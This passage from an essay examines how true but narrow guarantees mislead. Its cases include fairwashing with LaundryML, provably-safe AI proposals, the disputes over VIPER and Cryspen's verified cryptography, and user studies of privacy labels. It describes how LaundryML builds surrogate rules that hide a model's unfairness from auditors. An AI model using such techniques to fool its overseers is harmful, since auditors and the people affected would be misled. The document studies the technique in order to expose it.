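LaundryML was tested on two standard datasets. On the first, the original model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 points between men and women. LaundryML found rules that matched 90.8% of the model's predictions with a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the original model but last in the rules. On the second, the original model predicted whether offenders would commit another crime, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The best rules had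 a gap of 8 points but matched only 74.8% of the predictions, so an auditor who could compare them with the model's decisions might well become suspicious.

Individual explanations were even easier to manipulate. The researchers looked at 2,634 women for whom the income model had given the unfavourable prediction and had treated similar men and women differently. With β at 0.9, the program found rules for each woman that matched the model's prediction for her and showed no gap between men and women similar to her.

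A follow-up study suggests that auditors would struggle to catch this. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used four datasets and several kinds of model to build explanations that were less than half as unfair as the models, yet matched at least 81% of the models' decisions on one dataset and at least 90% on the other three. The explanations worked about as well for people outside the group they were built for, and for other models. An auditor therefore can't rely on a sudden drop in accuracy to expose it.

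### When the evidence is true

In these cases, the evidence misrepresents the system. The company falsely advertises a higher score on a capability test as a safety gain, and LaundryML's rules differ from the ones the company uses. A sound proof doesn't have this defect and can even prevent this kind of deception, as FairProof and OATH do by tying the lender to the model it uses.

The remaining case is a lender that proves something true and lets people take it for something else. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, extends the idea of fairwashing to cases like this, where a company picks a convenient method from the many available and creates a false impression that its system respects ethical values. Regoli and colleagues think a demand for "fair algorithms" is nearly meaningless until society makes many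 further choices, such as which groups to compare.

Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply to a lender. It approves 80% of the black men and white women, but only 20% of the black women and white men. The lender could truthfully certify that it approves 50% of applicants of each sex and each race. Regoli and colleagues point out a similar problem with age. People under 30 may do as well overall as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

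A benchmark score can mislead in the same way without being wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often use the Brier score to compare ways of improving a single model's calibration, and Ren and colleagues accept that it can work for this. But the score also rewards accuracy. When they compared different language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration. Someone who assumed that the model with the better Brier score was better calibrated could easily be wrong.

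AlgoSoc compares AI companies with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had peanuts retested for salmonella until the result came back negative. A developer could be tempted to keep adjusting the specification until a proof succeeds, which requires no false results. For the self-driving car that follows at 39.1 metres, the proof fails if the car in front may brake at 10 m/s², but succeeds if the developer lowers that assumption to 8 m/s². There may be good engineering reasons for the change, but a reader cannot tell from the finished proof whether there are.

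Anyone who accuses this developer of safety-washing therefore has to convince people that 8 m/s² was the wrong choice or that the advertising implied more than the proof shows. An auditor can expose LaundryML's rules by comparing them with the model, but checking this developer's proof would only confirm that it is correct. That could make the false impression harder to correct, and it makes the developer less clearly guilty, since every statement on the certificate is true.

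### The case for reading the specification

Supporters of formal guarantees argue that these guarantees have the opposite effect from the one critics describe. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems should carry proofs that they obey human-written rules, and that hardware should refuse to run any system without such a proof. One objection is that nobody could understand proofs about something as complicated as a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro agree, but say that nobody has to: "We only need to understand the specs and the proof verifier".

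This is a strong reply. A proof may be millions of lines long, and an AI system may have found it, but a simple program can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a verifier with only 300 lines of code. Once experts trust the verifier, nobody needs to examine the proof or the inner workings of the system, and everyone can concentrate on the specification. Writing the specification down also gives critics something definite to object to, such as a figure of 1 in 10,000.

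They also want people to choose the rules together. They compare their scheme to the approval of new drugs, with safety standards "agreed upon by society". Some of their proposed rules would govern how other rules change, for instance by setting a voting procedure. They suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Few people would dispute that rule on ethical grounds, so proving that a system follows it would lend little unearned legitimacy to a contested value choice.

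Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar case for explicit world models, and the argument applies beyond safety proofs. Judson and Feigenbaum quote Rediet Abebe and colleagues, who argue that algorithms can "lay bare the stakes" of a decision because somebody has to specify them precisely, which lets people challenge the values they find there. Judson and Feigenbaum reply that this depends on people understanding the parameters. Some are easy to understand. For example, one algorithm for ranking search results lets its user set the minimum and maximum number of results from each group near the top. Most people could have an opinion about those numbers, but far fewer could say whether ε should be 1 or 19.61.

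Even a short specification can hide most of the decisions. For example, a DNA synthesiser might provably make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Almost anyone could understand that one-line rule, but it doesn't show what the board decided in hard cases, such as whether to allow part of a dangerous virus that researchers need for a vaccine. Those decisions are all in the list, which might have thousands of entries.

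Tegmark and Omohundro show how easily the specification can be overlooked. In their next answer, about who will find the proofs, they write that people "merely need to understand the simple verifier code". They surely still expect people to read the specification, since they had just said so, but someone who read only that answer would not know it. They also want AI to help people write specifications, to make sure nothing is missing. Readers would then also need to know which parts came from the AI and whether anyone had questioned them.

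### Who actually looks

People may not read a specification even when they can inspect it, but cryptography is the best evidence that openness can work. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose its first standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, after an open competition in which teams attacked one another's designs. A researcher broke one candidate, Rainbow, in about 53 hours on a laptop. Two other researchers broke SIKE, which had reached a further round, in less than a day and claimed a $50,000 prize from Microsoft.

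Supporters of explicit specifications hope for exactly this, but the conditions were unusually good. The entrants were experts with a motive to find faults in rival designs, and success could establish a researcher's reputation. Even so, SIKE had received a lot of attention before anyone found the fatal weakness. Judson and Feigenbaum describe the length and depth of the competition's scrutiny as rare even for cryptography.

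The contestants were also looking for a kind of mistake that everyone would recognise. Once somebody has broken a code on a laptop, nobody can reasonably claim that it is secure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 deaths a year is what Judson and Feigenbaum call "unfalsifiable", because no practical technical test could show that it was the wrong choice. People who think the limit is too high can only argue against it, and those who set it can disagree indefinitely.

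Research on differential privacy suggests that experts may prefer other work to choosing ε. The definitions are public, and anyone in the field can see that the guarantee depends on ε. But two researchers who surveyed the field in 2020 counted about 225 variants of differential privacy and, according to Judson and Feigenbaum, gave the choice of ε only a short paragraph. Researchers may get more credit for a new theorem than for helping an agency choose ε.

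Research on fair testing had a similar history. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers developed mathematical measures of unfair discrimination in educational and employment tests. By the mid-1970s, they had found that several of these measures conflicted. This supports the view that formal definitions expose disagreements, but exposing this one didn't force anyone to resolve it. Regoli and colleagues report that this line of research had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade, probably in part because people couldn't agree on the underlying ethical and legal principles.

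Publishing a setting also doesn't reveal why somebody chose it. Dual EC DRBG was a standard method for generating random numbers for cryptography, with mathematical arguments for its security. Many researchers believe that the US National Security Agency built a backdoor into it through the choice of its constants. The published standard included those constants, but readers couldn't tell from them whether the agency had kept a secret key.

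The census dispute shows that people do examine value choices when they have enough at stake and some means of objecting. On this evidence, publishing a specification, even in full, makes scrutiny possible but does not ensure it. Readers also need to understand the settings, and experiments can help test whether they do. They also need a reason to care and someone who has to answer them.

### If the guarantees are out of reach

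Some critics of guaranteed safe AI object instead that nobody will be able to obtain the guarantees. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that formal methods can soon provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical that world models will match the world closely enough.

Supporters answer that a world model can be inexact as long as it allows for everything that might happen, even if it also allows for things that won't. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, a model in which a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 45. A system that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in the real case, because the real case is one of them.

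If Dickson is right, honest "provably safe" labels will be rare outside small components, and the main danger will be labels that claim a proof nobody has. If the supporters are right instead, such labels could become common. People would then have more reason to trust the proofs, and might be less inclined to question the value choices behind them. Technical success would therefore answer Dickson's objection but make the worry about legitimacy more pressing.

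The supporters' reply also again raises the question of who chooses. A model that always allowed for ice under the rear car would require Koopman and colleagues' gap of more than 700 metres, so someone has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to matter.

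## Case reports: disputes over software and hardware called verified

Dickson's doubts about proofs and the physical world are part of an argument that computer scientists began in the 1970s. Since then, sellers and researchers have called a microprocessor, distributed systems and cryptographic libraries "verified". Outsiders later checked these claims and found what some of the proofs did not cover.

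### The argument over program proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never earn the trust people place in good mathematics. After a mathematician publishes a proof, colleagues read it, explain it to one another and use the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a payroll program meets its specification is long, dull and useful only for that program, so hardly anyone would read it. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

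The usual answer today, given by Tegmark and Omohundro, is that a simple program can check the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report using AI to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. People still have to vouch for about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, or more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page.

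De Millo and his co-authors also pointed out that what people want from a program starts as an informal idea. The step from that idea to a formal specification must therefore be informal too, so no proof can cover it, even one checked by machine.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that we can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and we can learn only from experience whether the machine behaves as the axioms describe. Ten computer scientists signed a letter calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and complained that Fetzer was refuting a claim that people in the field did not make. The logician Jon Barwise replied more mildly that the same gap exists wherever anyone applies mathematics to the world.

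Row-hammer attacks confirm Fetzer's distinction, and few verification researchers would now deny it. But the signatories' complaint holds only if the people who sell verified products are as careful as the people who write the proofs. The marketing of a British microprocessor was already a test of whether they were.

### VIPER

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research centre of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people. The designers kept it simple so that they could reason about it mathematically. They described it at several levels of increasing detail: a specification of what each instruction should do, a model of the processor's main steps, a "block model" of its components, and the circuit of individual logic gates.

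Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a theorem-proving program called HOL to connect these levels. She proved that the model of the main steps matched the top specification, and completed part of a similar proof for the block model. Nobody produced such a proof for the gates. The designers instead used a program to check parts of the circuit against the block model in the cases they judged to matter.

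Sales material nevertheless presented VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with a proven design. Cohn objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that a proof relates one description to another, and that no one can prove a theorem about a physical chip or its designers' intentions. She also warned that the consequences could be catastrophic if people took the claims to mean that the design could not fail. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that the designers had simulated and checked VIPER extensively but had not formally verified it.

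Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the proof. The Ministry contested the allegation, and Charter went into liquidation before the case reached trial. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), notes that he and his colleagues had predicted in the 1980s that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof.

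The lawsuit was about whether all that checking amounted to proof, not about any bug in the chips. Some experts sided with the designers. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, argued that if only a complete machine-checked derivation counts as proof, then most of mathematics is unproven. His point about mathematics is fair, but it doesn't justify the sales material, because customers had no way to tell which sense of "proof" the sellers meant.

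Charter's suit is some evidence that a label can mislead even a company that works closely with the product, but the evidence is weak because Charter had lost money on VIPER and stood to gain by saying it had been misled.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to look for bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. Such systems are hard to test, which makes them good candidates for proof.

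Researchers found 16 bugs in systems described as verified. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the "shim", a layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. For example, a shim might assume each message arrives whole, although networks often deliver long messages in pieces. Three were in the specifications. The last two were in the tools that ran the proofs, where a fault could make developers believe a proof had succeeded when it hadn't.

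Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the communication protocols, the part that the developers had worked hardest to prove. The proofs therefore seem to have worked, and the bugs were mostly where the verified code interacted with everything else. The researchers then built a testing toolkit aimed at those places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

These were research prototypes, and few people's data depended on them. The same pattern has since appeared in software that a company promotes to customers.

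### What Cryspen proved and what it advertised

Cryspen writes cryptographic software and proves parts of it correct. Its library libcrux includes ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are standards from the US competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes proving that the company's ML-KEM code was correct and "panic free", meaning it can't crash with a runtime error.

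*Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein 2026) quotes an advertisement in which Cryspen described its implementations as "verified to be panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent". The claim in the technical documentation for libcrux was narrower, since one of the badges for verified components means that "most (or all)" of the component's default code is verified.

In November 2025, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two ARM computers. The fault was in a substitute routine that the verified code relied on when a processor lacked a particular instruction. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the routine as "an unverified fallback" and lists wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the results.

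Nadim Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography and so sells a rival kind of assurance, took up the case in February 2026. Its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes five more bugs in Cryspen's libraries. One was in code wrapped around a verified decryption routine. Given a corrupted message, the verified routine correctly returned an error, but the wrapper mishandled it and the program crashed. The file already contained a line that would have handled the error properly, but it was commented out.

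The most serious bug was in hpke-rs, a separate Cryspen library for encrypting messages. Its encryption is secure only if each message gets a number that the sender never reuses with the same key. The library used a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The numbers then began to repeat, which might let an attacker read or forge messages. Even at 1,000 messages a second, an affected application would take about 50 days to reach that limit. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an independent advisory, rates the bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10, but adds that applications that set up fresh encryption for each message are unaffected. Cryspen's own notice, recorded in OSV's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), describes the repair as a fix for a "potential overflow".

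### Cryspen's answer and the errors in the specification

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered a week after the first post in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argued that guarantees extend only to verified modules and that the rest needs careful review and testing. He admitted that he had introduced the fallback bug himself, in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing. He also said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely, but he maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

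Symbolic Software responded by reporting three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM shrinks some numbers to save space and later expands them. To expand a number that was shrunk to d bits, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round down, so programmers get the nearest whole number by first adding half the divisor, here half of 2ᵈ. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for the shrinking step, which divides by 3,329.

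With d = 4, the number 1 should expand to 208, which is (3,329 + 8)/16 rounded down. Cryspen's specification instead expanded it to 312, which is (3,329 + 1,664)/16 rounded down, and expanded zero to 104.

Symbolic Software claims that the specification was wrong for every input at each value of d that ML-KEM uses here. That is an exaggeration, because at d = 11 the two formulas agree for about 69% of inputs, including zero. The specification was still wrong, and a second formula, for encryption, left out a mathematical step. The third error was in a proof that relied on the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1.

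Symbolic Software agrees that the running code was right in both places where the specification was wrong. That fits an independent test by the blogger bshastry, who ran libcrux's ML-KEM about 10 million times alongside other implementations and found no difference. So Bhargavan's statement may be true of the code that users run.

But if, as this defence claims, the code follows the standard and the specification doesn't, then no sound proof could have shown that the code meets the specification. Running the full proof should have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's default settings made the proof tool accept these parts without checking them, while a status file in the same repository listed them as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that the repository "carefully documents what modules and properties we currently prove", and that developers must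 re-verify all the code before merging any change. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account unless "re-verify" includes runs that skip the slow proofs.

The companies also fell out over each other's conduct, which doesn't affect whether 1,664 was the right constant. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then adopted the fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Bhargavan doesn't discuss these claims in his post, though he asks reviewers to "work with us constructively".

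*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint revised 16 times, brings the total to 13 vulnerabilities. Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. He uses "verification theatre" for the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified. To test whether Cryspen was unusual, he examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure, but Amazon had documented the limits of its proofs more systematically and ran the proofs automatically.

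Cryspen's critics disagree about how severe the flaws are. Bernstein counts a flaw in signature software as severe only if an attacker can quickly forge signatures on new messages, and the two ML-DSA flaws that Kobeissi reported don't meet that test. But one of them contradicted Cryspen's claim that its ML-DSA verifier was panic free. RustSec's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026) records that a malformed signature could crash the verifier.

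### Sorting the failures

The cases went wrong in different ways, and some went wrong in more than one. The table includes the access-control violations in seL4's specification.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Sellers claimed a proven design, but the formal proof stopped above the gates | Label wider than the proof |
| Distributed systems, 11 bugs | Verified code relied on faulty connecting code | False assumption |
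| Distributed systems, 3 bugs | The specification failed to capture what users needed | Incomplete specification |
| Distributed systems, 2 bugs | Faulty tools could make a failed proof look successful | Wrong proof |
| libcrux fallback | Verified code relied on a faulty substitute routine | False assumption |
| ML-DSA crash | Cryspen advertised as panic free code that could crash | Label wider than the proof |
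| ML-KEM rounding and encryption formulas | The specification differed from the standard, and the default settings skipped the proof | Wrong specification; label wider than the proof |
| ML-KEM 12-bit numbers | The default settings accepted a false statement unchecked | Wrong proof; label wider than the proof |
| seL4 access control | The specification let programs gain rights they should not have had | Incomplete specification |

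Some bugs are hard to classify. The counter bug in hpke-rs belongs under "label wider than the proof" only if customers had reason to think Cryspen's verification claims covered that library. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) describes another libcrux bug, which could make the software accept an invalid signature if the attacker had also created the key. The advisory doesn't state whether Cryspen counted that code as verified.

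These cases strongly support the claim that code can conform to its specification and still be unsafe. Bhargavan himself gives perhaps the clearest example, from HACL*, an older verified library that he helped build. Its developers twice discovered that they had verified code against a faulty specification, so the code was wrong even though it conformed, and they had to change both the code and the proofs.

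Hardly any of the failures involved a disputed value, however. Nobody thinks a message counter should return to zero, and once Symbolic Software had pointed out the rounding error, anyone could check the formula against the published standard. The cases show that mistakes in a specification can last a long time (about 18 months for the rounding error), but not how long a contested setting, such as a limit on deaths, would last.

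The evidence that audiences over-read labels is much weaker. Kobeissi asserts that users take "formally verified" to mean more than it does, but he examined code and documents and didn't survey users. Cohn feared the same mistake but didn't measure it. Both cases do show sellers making claims that were broader than their proofs. A customer who believed that libcrux's ML-DSA code could not crash had understood the advertisement correctly, and she might have been safe with a more accurate one.

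More accurate labelling is feasible. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which describes proofs about Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, reports that the developers marked the boundary of the verified code in the source files. Programmers who open a file can see which functions the proofs cover, but people who only use the finished product will not see these marks.

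### The failures nobody reports

We can't estimate how often verified systems fail from a collection of disputes, because auditors write papers when they find bugs and customers sue when chips don't work. Verification also removes many mistakes before anyone outside the company could hear of them. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple's proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA code, which in rare cases would have given wrong output. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Apple fixed the code before releasing it, and we know about the mistake only because the company chose to publicise it.

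Bernstein cites a study of security flaws announced between 2010 and 2020, which found 0.45 for every 1,000 lines added to one widely used cryptographic library and 1.19 for another. Across the libraries studied, about 27% of the flaws were cryptographic. At those rates, HACL*'s 135,000 lines would have had about 16 to 44 cryptographic flaws. Bhargavan reports only "several bugs" of any kind in nine years of use, mostly in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The comparison is crude, because software generated most of HACL*'s lines and Bhargavan is describing his own project. Even so, the proofs very probably made some difference.

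The seL4 microkernel is probably the best-known verified system with a good record. Its developers tested the code before starting the main proof, but the proof still exposed another 144 defects. Later, a US military research programme gave professional attackers control of one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 to keep its programs apart. The attackers could not break out of that part or interfere with the flight.

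The team also publishes what the proof assumes. The hardware must work as its manual describes. The code that starts the machine must be correct, and so must a few hundred lines written in the processor's own instructions. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be trustworthy or switched off. The main proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which the time operations take reveals one program's secrets to another.

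## Experiments and surveys: how people respond to guarantees and seals

Neither Cohn nor Kobeissi surveyed users, but other researchers have studied how people react to equations in research papers, formal specifications, privacy guarantees, certification labels on AI systems, and official terms for new drugs. This evidence is indirect, because none of the studies showed people an AI system labelled "provably safe" and measured whether they then questioned its specification.

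### A meaningless equation

The argument about mathematical authority assumes that people give credit to mathematics they can't follow. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 American adults with a postgraduate degree and some experience reading research. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay.

Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract. Participants then rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100.

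| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall gain is modest, and ratings varied so much from person to person that the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2 and 8 points. General research experience didn't make people less impressed, since those who had read more than 100 papers were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training did, but he didn't test this directly.

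One weakness of the experiment is that Eriksson compared the abstract containing the extra sentence only with one that lacked it. A reader who skipped the equation would still have learned that the researchers had built a model, and might reasonably have given them credit for the additional work. A third version, with an irrelevant sentence in plain English, would have helped to separate that credit from the effect of the equation itself.

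The effect may not be limited to mathematics either. Eriksson cites an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. If any unfamiliar expertise has this effect, "provably safe" may impress people no more than "clinically tested" does.

The study gives some support to the idea that people read too much into a mathematical label. But Eriksson's participants rated research, and he didn't ask whether they accepted its assumptions or wanted to know who had chosen them.

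### Checking a specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to concentrate on the specification and leave the proof to a simple program. This works only if people can tell a good specification from a bad one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for humans to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

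The participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who stood still. Each participant saw the starting positions and a specification of what blue had to do, and then judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether the specification was impossible to satisfy or allowed a losing plan.

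Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and then return home, but omits the red players. Many plans that satisfy it will win, but a plan that runs straight into a red player also satisfies it, so the specification is invalid. The access-control rules in seL4's specification had the same kind of gap.

Participants judged 30 cases each and got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about the ones that could let blue lose. Siu and colleagues think many people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

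Participants were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better on average, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Putting the specifications into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English to the formulas.

The same bias appears in an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, whose data Siu and colleagues reanalysed. Students and researchers who already knew a related logic had to decide whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better overall, but had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the rules.

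This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a specification will expose its faults. Participants were told to look for faults and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and they still approved most of the specifications that could fail. But nobody told them that the specification came with a proof, so the experiment didn't test whether a label makes people look less closely. The faults were also technical, and the questions had right answers. Deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is too high takes a different skill, and people may be better at it.

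Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to real robots because their participants were new to the task. They suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, which would make it harder to approve a specification by default. For a self-driving car, that could mean showing the cautious and tight following distances side by side.

### A guarantee that comes in different strengths

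Differential privacy, the method behind the US census dispute, is a closer comparison to "provably safe" AI. Its guarantee is mathematically proven, but the protection weakens as ε rises, and somebody has to choose ε. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) illustrate this in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* with a survey technique that is older than the theory.

A researcher wants to know how many students at a school have used illegal drugs. Each student secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A student who has used drugs answers yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who hasn't answers yes with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

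A yes from any one student proves little, but the researcher can still estimate the true share. If 40% of the students answer yes, that share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%.

If the students instead roll a die first and answer at random only if they roll a 1, the probability of a yes becomes 11/12 for those who have used drugs and 1/12 for those who haven't, and ε rises to ln 11, or about 2.4. The researcher gets a more accurate estimate, but a yes is now strong evidence that the student has used drugs. The researcher would probably prefer the die and the students the coin. Both methods are differentially private, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose preference should prevail.

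In this example the students scramble their own answers, which computer scientists call local differential privacy. In the central version, an organisation collects everyone's true answers and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, as the US Census Bureau does. A hacker who breaks in or a court that demands the files can then get the true answers. Someone who hears only that a system is "differentially private" doesn't know which version it uses or how large ε is.

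Companies have benefited from this silence, perhaps deliberately. Apple did not at first publish the value of ε it used when collecting data from its customers' devices. Researchers who reverse-engineered its software found that the privacy loss was well above what academics usually consider reasonable. One of the inventors of differential privacy has since called for a public register of ε values, out of concern about "privacy theatre", in which people feel better protected but are not.

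### Whether people noticed the strength

Smart and colleagues tested for privacy theatre in large online surveys. They told participants that the study would collect data from their web browsers showing which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year, and that software would change some of the answers at random before sending them. The researchers didn't collect any browsing data, and explained this at the end.

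The software's chance of changing each answer was 1%, 25% or 49%. At 1%, it would change about two of the 200 answers. At 49%, each answer would be little better than a coin toss. The guarantee covers all 200 answers, so their contributions to ε add up. At 1%, ε is 200 × ln(0.99/0.01), or about 919. Smart and colleagues give the three values as 920, 220 and 9, apparently rounding up.

They first compared four explanations of differential privacy to find the clearest, then compared that one with explanations like the ones companies use, which leave out how much noise the software adds. They expected a good explanation to make people less willing to share when the protection was poor.

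The explanations had little effect on participants' willingness to share. Most had decided before they read about the privacy protection, and fewer than 25% changed their minds afterward. Many said they trusted or distrusted the research team, or that they had nothing to hide. Participants thought they had understood the explanations well but did badly on questions about them. Many believed the method protected them only from hackers, when it would also have protected them from the researchers.

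This result doesn't fully support either side. The guarantee mattered little to most participants. As critics would expect, people paid little attention to how strong it was. But privacy theatre is supposed to persuade people to hand over more data, and vague explanations didn't do that.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, reached a similar result with different methods. They ran two Mechanical Turk surveys of 2,424 people in total. Participants imagined being asked to share their salary with a pay transparency initiative, or their medical records with a research charity. In the first survey, 1,216 people said which possible leaks they would want to know more about before deciding. The table compares their answers with the protection that a typical system would give.

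| Possible leak | People who wanted to know more | Central version protects? | Local version protects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | No | Yes |
| To the organisation that collects it | 55.3% | No | Yes |
| To hackers | 52.1% | No | Yes |
| To a data analyst | 43.5% | No | Yes |
| Through published graphs | 40.8% | Yes | Yes |
| To the police, with a court order | 39.8% | No | Yes |

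So the central version typically protects against only one of the six leaks, and that leak ranked fifth among people's concerns. For some of the other leaks, the stated level of risk affected whether people agreed to share. Among people who worried about hackers, those told there was no risk of a hack had almost three times the odds of agreeing to share, compared with those told that a hack was more likely than a break-in to their bank account. For leaks through graphs, the stated risk made no significant difference.

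The second survey tested the descriptions of differential privacy that organisations use. Cummings and colleagues collected 76 of them from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six. One called it the "gold standard" in data privacy, another mentioned that Apple and Uber use it, and a third promised that people run "almost no risk" by joining a dataset. None gave a value for ε or explained whether the system was central or local.

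The descriptions raised people's expectations of privacy, though the leaks they expected protection from varied with the description. Whether those expectations were correct depended on the system. Someone who concluded that hackers could not learn her salary would usually be right about a local system and wrong about a central one, where she would have read too much into the label.

Yet none of the six descriptions made people more willing to share their data than a control group that heard nothing about differential privacy. This conflicts with an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues, in which promises of differential privacy did increase sharing, especially of sensitive information. The difference may arise because Xiong and colleagues tested whether participants had understood the description, showed it again to those who hadn't, and excluded anyone who failed a second time. Perhaps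 the guarantee mainly persuades people who understand it, which is nearly the opposite of what critics fear. But people who pass such a test may also be more attentive or more trusting.

People do seem to respond to ε when somebody explains it in a form they can use. For *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues surveyed 963 people to compare ways of explaining the strength of the guarantee. Two of the methods used odds, which for the drug survey could mean telling people that 75 out of 100 students who had used drugs would answer yes, compared with 25 out of 100 who hadn't. These explanations worked better than examples of the scrambled data, and people became less willing to share as the protection weakened.

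Judson and Feigenbaum doubted that most people could form a view about ε. These results suggest that people can judge its consequences for themselves, even if they couldn't choose between 1 and 19.61, but that their chance to do so depends on the wording. Researchers are still working on how to explain differential privacy. *Models Matter* (2024) concerns how to set accurate expectations for the local and central versions, and *We Need a Standard* (2025) draws on experts to develop a privacy label.

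### Seals on AI systems

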